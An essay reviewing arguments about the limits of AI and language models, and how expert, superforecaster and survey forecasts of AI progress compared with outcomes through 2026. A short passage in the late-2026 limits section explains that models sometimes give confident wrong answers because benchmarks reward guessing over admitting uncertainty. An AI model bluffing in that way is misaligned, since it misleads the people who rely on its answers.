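The mathematics in the arguments from Gödel's theorem and from intractability is sound, but the first assumes that machines must be consistent, and the second that human behaviour is as hard to learn as an arbitrary pattern. Bar-Hillel was right that his sentence requires knowledge of the world, but he assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down. Searle was right that a person can follow rules for Chinese symbols without learning Chinese, but he assumed that a system understands only if the part following the rules does. The arguments go wrong in these assumptions about real machines. Many readers of Minsky and Papert made a similar mistake when they applied a theorem about simple perceptrons to networks with many layers.

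One way to find a false premise in these arguments is to apply them to people. Mathematicians do mathematics although nobody has proved that their beliefs are consistent, and children learn without being given a universal encyclopedia. People understand Chinese although no single nerve cell does. Children also learn to behave like other people from a limited number of examples, with help from whatever evolution has built in. An argument that would also rule out human intelligence must have a false premise, unless brains and computers differ in a relevant way. Penrose proposed that the difference is physics that no computer can simulate, and Searle proposed that it is the brain's causal powers. Neither showed that a machine would need these to do the work that people do.

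## How have claims about the limits of language models turned out?

No machine's performance could have refuted Searle's argument. Since 2020, critics of language models have mostly made claims that can be tested. Several named a task they thought these models could not do, and some published the exact questions, so anyone can try them on a newer model. Newer models have done nearly all of these tasks. How much this counts against the critics depends on which models they were writing about.

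### Learning meaning from text alone

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what someone intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language.

In their main example, two people live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable, learns to predict one person's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus can manage small talk. But when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what a coconut is and can only send a vague compliment. It also can't help when she asks how to fight off a bear with sticks.

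Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on text to fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". They tried two small tests on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. One of its suggestions about the bear was to place the sticks over your head. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text.

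The claim about arithmetic had failed by the time it was presented at a conference in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. After a few worked examples, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test.

The bear example is less clear. Current language models give sensible advice about bears, but developers have also trained them on people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller exempted systems that learn from more than text, such as captioned photographs or reading tests with marked answers, so they could fairly say that their argument does not cover today's models. The argument would then be much less important, because it would no longer show a limit of the systems people use.

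Bender and Koller also considered whether enough text might make up for the octopus's lack of contact with the world. They argued that it would not, because people constantly want to express new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system that has learned general patterns does not need to store each reply separately. Bar-Hillel had made the same mistake about his universal encyclopedia. GPT-3, for example, did not need to have seen every sum to do arithmetic.

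### Questions that defeated GPT-2

The psychologist Gary Marcus published a longer set of tests, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, in The Gradient in January 2020. He gave GPT-2 the beginnings of short stories to complete. When someone put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It gave the total for four plates with one cookie each as 24, and described a person who grew up in Hamburg as speaking fluent English. GPT-2 scored about 20.6 per cent on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had introduced the month before.

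Marcus concluded that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. He was right about GPT-2, and he was careful to write that learning from data alone had failed "so far". But his advice would have led researchers away from the approach that soon solved the problems he had raised. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists had quickly disappeared in later models. Marcus replied that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

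In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander described this as a cycle in which a critic finds a trivial task that a new model fails, a larger model does the task, and the critic finds another. The psychologist Steven Pinker was among those who expected the cycle to end, because he doubted that every larger GPT model would avoid the blunders of the one before. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs. People now use language models for both every day.

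A list of failures is limited evidence. Before Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 later in 2020, they tried their questions on a game that ran on a version of it and dropped those the game answered sensibly. They disclosed this but kept no record of the dropped questions, so their results show that GPT-3 made strange mistakes, but not how often.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a bolder claim on a podcast in January 2022. He said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because this is too obvious for any text to explain. By 2023, OpenAI's models were answering questions about this example correctly. Their training data may have included LeCun's example by then, but they could also handle variations on it. LeCun was probably right that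 few people write this fact down, but he wrongly assumed that a model can learn only what somebody has stated. Many stories about trays, carts and earthquakes imply that objects move with the surface they rest on.

### Plans, multiplication and puzzles

Other researchers tested language models on hundreds of problems at a time, which makes their results easier to compare with later ones.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested how well language models plan, partly with problems like those in SHRDLU's world. The model reads a description of some stacks of blocks and must list the moves that would rearrange them into different stacks. The group also disguised the problems by replacing words such as "stack" with unrelated ones, without changing the logic. Language models did far worse on the disguised version, although a conventional planning program does equally well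 on both, which suggests that the models were relying on familiar wording.

Nouha Dziri and colleagues (2023) studied tasks with many dependent steps, such as long multiplication. They argued that models match fragments of problems they have seen instead of carrying out the whole procedure, and that small errors build up. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000.

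François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles called ARC in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle uses a different rule, Chollet hoped nobody could succeed by memorising. His foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025.

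| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Block planning | GPT-4: about 35% (2023) | o1-preview: 98% (September 2024) |
| Disguised block planning | No language model above 5% | o1-preview: 53% (September 2024) |
| Multiplying two four-digit numbers | GPT-4: 4% (2023) | o1 fairly accurate up to nine digits (September 2024) |
| ARC, first set | GPT-3: 0%; GPT-4o: 5% | o3: 76%, or 88% with much more computing (December 2024) |
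| ARC-AGI-2 | All models below 10% (March 2025) | Gemini 3 Deep Think: 85% (February 2026) |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. This matters for judging the critics, because Kambhampati had claimed that language models cannot plan by themselves, and he regarded o1 as a different kind of system. He had also shown that GPT-4 could solve 82 per cent of the block problems when a separate program checked each plan and reported the errors, for up to fifteen rounds. Chollet had long said that language models would need some kind of search to solve ARC, and he called o3's result a genuine breakthrough.

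Both men were therefore largely right about models that answer immediately. But o1 and o3 are still neural networks that produce text one piece at a time, so anyone who took the early scores as a limit on that approach was proved wrong within about two years. The claims of Dziri and colleagues have fared somewhat worse, because they had also trained models to write out their working and found that these still failed on numbers longer than those in the training examples. Their calculation about errors is correct only if a model never corrects its mistakes, and reasoning models often do.

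The weakness that Kambhampati's group found has shrunk but not disappeared. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many planning problems as LAMA, a well-established conventional planner. GPT-5's score still fell when they disguised the words in the problems.

### What the theorems about transformers prove

Mathematical results seemed to support the critics. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer works on all the words at once but can build only on what earlier layers have produced. If GPT-3 answers immediately, it has only 96 successive stages of calculation to find the first word of its answer, however long the question is.

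In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer of limited numerical precision can compute in a single pass only what a circuit of fixed depth can. The circuit may get wider as the input gets longer, but not deeper.

Suppose someone lines up five cups and repeatedly swaps pairs of them, and a model has to give the final order. Most experts believe that no circuit of fixed depth can do this for lists of swaps of every length, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, any transformer that answers immediately will fail on some long enough list, however it is trained.

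In a second paper from the same year, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how to get around the limit. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from it. The model can write down the order of the cups after the first swap, then after the second, and so on, and each step is easy. They proved that if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way. If GPT-3 wrote 10,000 words before answering, its calculation could run through 960,000 successive layers instead of 96.

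The first theorem is true, but people who cited it as a limit on language models in general made the same mistake as many readers of *Perceptrons* by applying a sound result to a machine it does not describe. The second theorem shows only that suitable connection strengths exist. It does not show that training will find them or that a real model will avoid errors along the way.

Tools and feedback also make a difference. *LEAP* (2026) reports tests on the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to write complete computer-checkable proofs directly, it solved none of them in 128 attempts per problem. A system that built its proofs in stages and used feedback on them solved all twelve.

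### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved, and not by a computer. That year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely AI was to solve another or to "substantially assist" in solving one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who come from industry, universities and policy organisations.

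According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of the experts answered between 18 August and 15 September. Their median probabilities were 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. They disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter gave 50 per cent or more and another quarter gave 10 per cent or less.

Many of the doubters thought the current kind of language model could not do it. Several called for "entirely new architectures", and one expert wrote that current AI did not seem able to do creative mathematics of this sort at all. They pointed out that at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI had just reached gold-medal standard, gifted teenagers have an afternoon to solve problems that known techniques can solve. The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close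 to solving one of the problems, perhaps within 12 to 18 months.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) explains that the proof shows a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force and with finite energy, can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. The Clay Institute states the problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system proved the two that say that smooth flows can break down.

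OpenAI had set the model to work on all six open problems a week earlier. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes the company's account, according to which the agents found the proof after about 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that there were 10,000 agents.

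People dispute the credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI from Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of their work. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) records the view that two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, deserve the most credit. The dispute barely changes the verdict on AI's ability, because the panel's question also covered substantial help from AI.

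In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who has a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, explains the criteria for officially resolving the question. AI has "substantially assisted" if five mathematicians who specialise in the problem would agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without it. The problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which requires that a qualifying outlet publish it, at least two years pass, and mathematicians generally accept it.

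The two-year wait means that a proof from September 2026 cannot count before late 2028, so the forecast for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". Mayland noticed the rule in advance and gave probabilities of 2 per cent for 2027, 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040. The forecast for 2030 could still resolve as "yes" or "no". Seven years passed between the publication of the Poincaré proof and the award of its prize. If the prize for the Navier–Stokes proof takes as long, a problem that AI solved in 2026 will count as unsolved in 2030.

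This makes a large difference to the scores. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", an expert who said 10 per cent will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the question had been whether AI would find a correct proof by then, the same expert would get 0.81. Nobody can be sure which question each expert had in mind, but anyone who had applied the two-year rule would have answered close to zero for 2027, as Mayland did. The median of 10 per cent therefore suggests that many of the experts were thinking about what AI could do. If so, they greatly underestimated it.

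The evidence so far also goes against the doubters' main reason. The agents worked by writing, sending each other 2.7 million messages, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests an entirely new architecture. The optimists on the panel had expected improved language models to be enough, especially with tools such as Lean. Journalists had reported that the problem Hassabis meant was Navier–Stokes. He was nearly right about the timing but wrong about which company would solve it.

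Other forecasters had similar expectations. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize problem at 38 per cent, on isinlor's (2020) question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*. But some short-term doubt was justified. On another Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023), forecasters put the chance of a solution before July 2025 at 0.1 per cent, and no AI system had solved one by then.

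The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the Navier-Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". On 20 November, Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls this a moment of "enormous historic significance", but the institute still wants mathematicians to understand the proofs before it awards any prize. OpenAI has said it will not claim the money.

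### Recent promises that failed

Optimists have also made bad predictions in the same years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the creators of AlexNet, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that neural networks would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Programs did match radiologists at particular tasks, such as finding cancers on mammograms. But radiologists also choose which scans to take, combine them with the patient's history and advise other doctors. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Five years was too short even for image analysis, and following his advice would have made a shortage of radiologists worse.

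Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. He did not say whose code, but his words sounded like a prediction about programming in general. In April, AI suggestions had contributed to well over 30 per cent of Google's new code, and there is no good evidence that the industry as a whole had reached 90 per cent by September. By October, Amodei was saying that the prediction was true of many teams at Anthropic. It failed on its natural reading, though leading AI companies did reach 90 per cent not long afterwards.

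Companies also promised that 2025 would be the year of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions. Newport collects several of these promises in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. His colleague Kevin Weil gave filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as example tasks. Agents did become useful to programmers, but those for other office work performed poorly. One spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website.

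Altman had written only that agents "may" arrive, so his wording is hard to fault, but his sentence was still a badly misleading guide for a business deciding how many people to hire in 2025. Programming was easier for agents than most office work because programs can often be tested automatically. The optimists seem to have assumed that success in programming would carry over quickly to other work.

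Some critics then made the opposite mistake. Marcus told Newport that the language models behind these agents could never deliver on the promises. In January 2026 the technology writer Ed Zitron said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu points out in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that Zitron's statements, taken together, imply very little progress between December 2023 and August 2026, though Zitron admitted limited improvements in mid-2026. The ARC scores alone show that he was wrong about this lack of progress. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was more careful. He said that the industry had been overpredicting and that "the Decade of the Agent" would be a more accurate name.

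### Limits in late 2026

Language models still sometimes give a confident wrong answer when they don't know the right one. Part of the reason is that many benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher on average than one that admits it doesn't know.

Most open mathematical problems also remain too hard for current models on a modest budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with $300 of computing per problem. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 per cent), and four other models solved none. Astra's solutions cost roughly $10,000 each, which is cheap for a result that would merit a paper in a good journal. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, so the test shows little about what a model could do with more time.

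People had chosen all the problems in the test, so it also leaves out part of a mathematician's work. The mathematician Daniel Litt writes that finding the statements of crucial intermediate results is "often much more difficult than proving them". Agents must have found many such statements on the way to the Navier–Stokes proof, but people had posed the main question decades earlier. Neither result shows how well AI can choose a new question that is worth years of other people's work.

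## How accurate have numerical forecasts of AI progress been?

Hinton and Amodei chose what to predict, and people remember their predictions partly because they were striking. Since 2016, researchers have also asked hundreds of people the same set of questions, with dates, scores or probabilities as answers. These surveys give a fairer picture of what informed people expected. Forecasters usually underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks and in mathematics, sometimes expecting results decades later than they came. When they were wrong about robots, games and public opinion, they more often predicted too much change.

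### Benchmark scores

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor who studies machine learning, ran a forecasting contest on Hypermind about two new benchmarks. MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the best language model could solve about 7 per cent of them. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. GPT-3 scored 44 per cent on it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

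According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters in the contest expected the best models to score 13 per cent on MATH and 57 per cent on MMLU by June 2022. The actual scores were 50 and 68. The forecasters had predicted about half of the improvement on MMLU but only about a seventh of the improvement on MATH. They had thought a MATH score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. They had some reason for caution, since the researchers who created MATH had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got bigger. Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters. His forecasts for July 2023 were much better, and the scores fell near the middle of the ranges he had predicted.

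The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a larger tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the scores models later reached. Superforecasters had assigned 9.3 per cent to the result on MATH, 7.2 per cent to the result on MMLU and 20.1 per cent to the result on QuALITY, a test of questions about long passages. The specialists had assigned 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. Both groups underestimated progress, even though the surprising scores of June 2022 came out around the time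 the tournament began.

Forecasters on Metaculus made the same kind of error. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the site, with prize money, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of new research papers. Across all the questions, these errors cancelled out and the forecasts looked unbiased. About 70 per cent of the forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over the range that the question allowed, which is a very easy baseline to beat.

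Prieto doubts that all of these questions were about AI. Some were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the number of papers that appear in six months, which depends a lot on conference deadlines. The underestimates of benchmark scores are therefore more informative.

By 2025 at least one group was forecasting benchmark scores well. Around the start of that year, 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of it in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The research group Epoch AI analysed their answers. Most respondents came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and about three-quarters reported some experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were unusually inclined to predict fast progress. The last column of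 the table shows the improvement in their median forecast as a share of the actual improvement.

| Benchmark | Score when survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of improvement predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
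| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

These forecasts are much better than those of 2021, but the FrontierMath result was partly luck. OpenAI announced results for its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best known score from 2 per cent to about 24. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 per cent too low and those made afterwards were about 10 per cent too high, so the overall median was almost exactly right. On Cybench, many respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publicise how well their models could hack.

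The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose Millennium Prize forecasts were also too low, did worse on programming. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

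The error looks smaller when counted in problems solved. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number AI could solve. The experts were still clearly too pessimistic, since their forecast of 14 per cent amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five with a year still to go.

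### Hard milestones

The worst forecast in the 2022 tournament concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard there in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 per cent, and specialists 8.6 per cent. The Brier scores for this one question are:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Specialists: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

The specialists thought gold was nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups gave it such low probabilities that their scores are close to 1, the worst possible.

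Surveys of machine-learning researchers cover a wider range of milestones. In 2016 Katja Grace asked researchers who had published at two leading conferences when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and 352 replied. She repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 and received about 740 replies, mostly from different people. In 2023 Scott Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*, with the help of three judges. The table gives some of the median predicted dates, with the outcomes for the two mathematical tasks updated to 2026.

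| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write an essay for a high-school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple sorting algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
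| Beat the best human players at StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
| Prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

Alexander found the first survey's forecasts astonishingly good. Six of the milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later, so the researchers seemed to have no overall bias. But Planned Obsolescence notes that AI progressed more slowly than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming.

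The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. By the time Alexander graded them, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all before the median date. Researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of being reached so soon. At least three had already been reached when the researchers answered. The poker program Pluribus had beaten a World Series champion in 2019, but in 2022 the median researcher expected this to happen in 2027. Researchers may have been confused by questions about milestones that had already been reached, but that cannot explain their forecasts for the five that OpenAI's ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. They had expected those to take between four and ten years.

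Alexander suggests that many researchers were choosing a delay that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. If a fairly hard task always sounds about six years away, people will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. The evidence partly supports him, since the median date moved three years later between surveys six years apart, and a fixed delay would have moved it six. The researchers' answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but when Grace asked about every occupation, the median answer was 2138.

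Alexander's favourable verdict on the 2016 survey now looks too generous. In 2023 he could grade only the milestones that AI had reached or that were already overdue, which left out the most distant forecasts, and these turned out to have the largest errors. AI was proving important new theorems about 40 years before the median forecast of 2066, and it solved every problem in a Putnam competition about 25 years early. Researchers' 2022 forecasts were within about a year for the Putnam but still more than a decade too late for theorems.

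### The length of tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long each one takes them.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks several times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.
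4. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. Its 80 per cent horizon is shorter, because agents are more reliable on short tasks.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, members of the LEAP panel forecast the longest 80 per cent horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for members of the public. The best model at the start of the survey had reached 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

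The experts' forecast was reasonable given the data they had. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, and extending that trend from 1.5 hours gives roughly 3.5 hours by the end of December. But the 1.5-hour figure would soon be out of date, and progress had sped up.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The 27-hour figure is for 50 per cent success, so it can't be compared directly with the panel's 3.4 hours. But METR has found that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons grow at similar rates. A single doubling since May would put the 80 per cent horizon above six hours, so the panel's forecasts for 2026 were almost certainly too low.

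Its longer forecasts look worse. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours by 2030. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes, so even at the old rate, models would reach it in early 2027.

One forecaster who extended the trend more boldly did better. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* starts from a 50 per cent horizon of about five hours at the beginning of 2026. The older trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but the forecaster predicted 24 because progress might have been speeding up. The forecaster soon thought even 24 hours was too low, though it is close to METR's figure of 27 hours.

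We can trust METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing more than its estimate of any particular horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow.

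METR also warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal projects. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecast can therefore be accurate for METR's tests and still badly overestimate what AI can do in an office.

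How closely the scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, has matched actual progress depends on the measure. It describes AI systems that speed up AI research until they take it over. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who helped write the scenario, say that the speedup in research from AI at Anthropic is now about five months ahead of it. Naam, however, finds that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google report. Both comparisons could be correct, but the first relies on METR's rough estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as AI companies used to. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

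### Revenue, spending and public concern

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast revenue less accurately than benchmark scores. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

An outdated starting figure explains part of this error. The survey gave the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would give about $22 billion from the correct total. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue multiplied by almost five.

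Some respondents gave a range they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 per cent of these ranges contained the answer, about as many as should have. For revenue, only 58 per cent did. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years were too confident that AI companies would earn less than they actually did.

They made the opposite mistake about public opinion. The median respondent predicted that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual figure was about 0.6 per cent, up from roughly 0.4. Some of those with the highest forecasts had expected job losses and safety worries to alarm the public much sooner.

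Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 for models acting autonomously and 30 for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent every time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. The forecast for chemical, biological and nuclear threats was too low because many respondents thought models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat. OpenAI's criterion could also be met if models gave people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a threat of this type, but these respondents did not expect that either.

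Other economic forecasts have not all been wrong in the same direction. On Metaculus, forecasts of technology companies' market value and similar figures were slightly too high, but the error was small enough to be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and specialists thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that Google had already spent more than that on computing power for its Gemini Ultra model, announced in December 2023.

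Nearly all the large errors in forecasts for benchmarks and mathematics were underestimates. The pattern is less clear for economic forecasts, because economic results depend on customers, investors and governments as well as on what AI can do. The promises about AI agents in 2025 were not met, even though agents were improving quickly. Revenue, however, grew faster than some of the most optimistic people expected.

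### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

The specialists in the 2022 tournament were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters. Across four AI questions (the three benchmarks and the Olympiad), they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with 9.7 per cent for the superforecasters. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

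The specialists may simply have been more optimistic about technology. Climate specialists also expected more progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the specialists forecast 0.6 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. This suggests that the AI specialists' greater accuracy on four questions is weak evidence of special insight, though it does not show that their reasoning was poor, because the climate specialists were different people.

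Neither group's members could beat two simple baselines, assuming no change and assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many people's forecasts greatly improved accuracy. The median may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it did not beat assuming that the trend would continue.

This result covers all 38 questions. Many concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, and a simple rule is hard to beat on such questions. "No change" would have been a terrible forecast for MATH. Extending a trend also involves choosing which trend to use and how far back to start it. In 2021, extending the slow rise in MATH scores as models grew would have predicted far too little progress, but in 2026 extending the trend in time horizons gave a useful estimate. The rule works best when the series of measurements is long and forecasters don't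 rely on an outdated figure.

### AI models as forecasters

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested how well six language models could forecast scientific advances. Their test, CUSP, uses 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. The models had to predict whether scientists would achieve a given result by a certain date, which of four methods would work, and when the result would appear. They also had to propose methods of their own.

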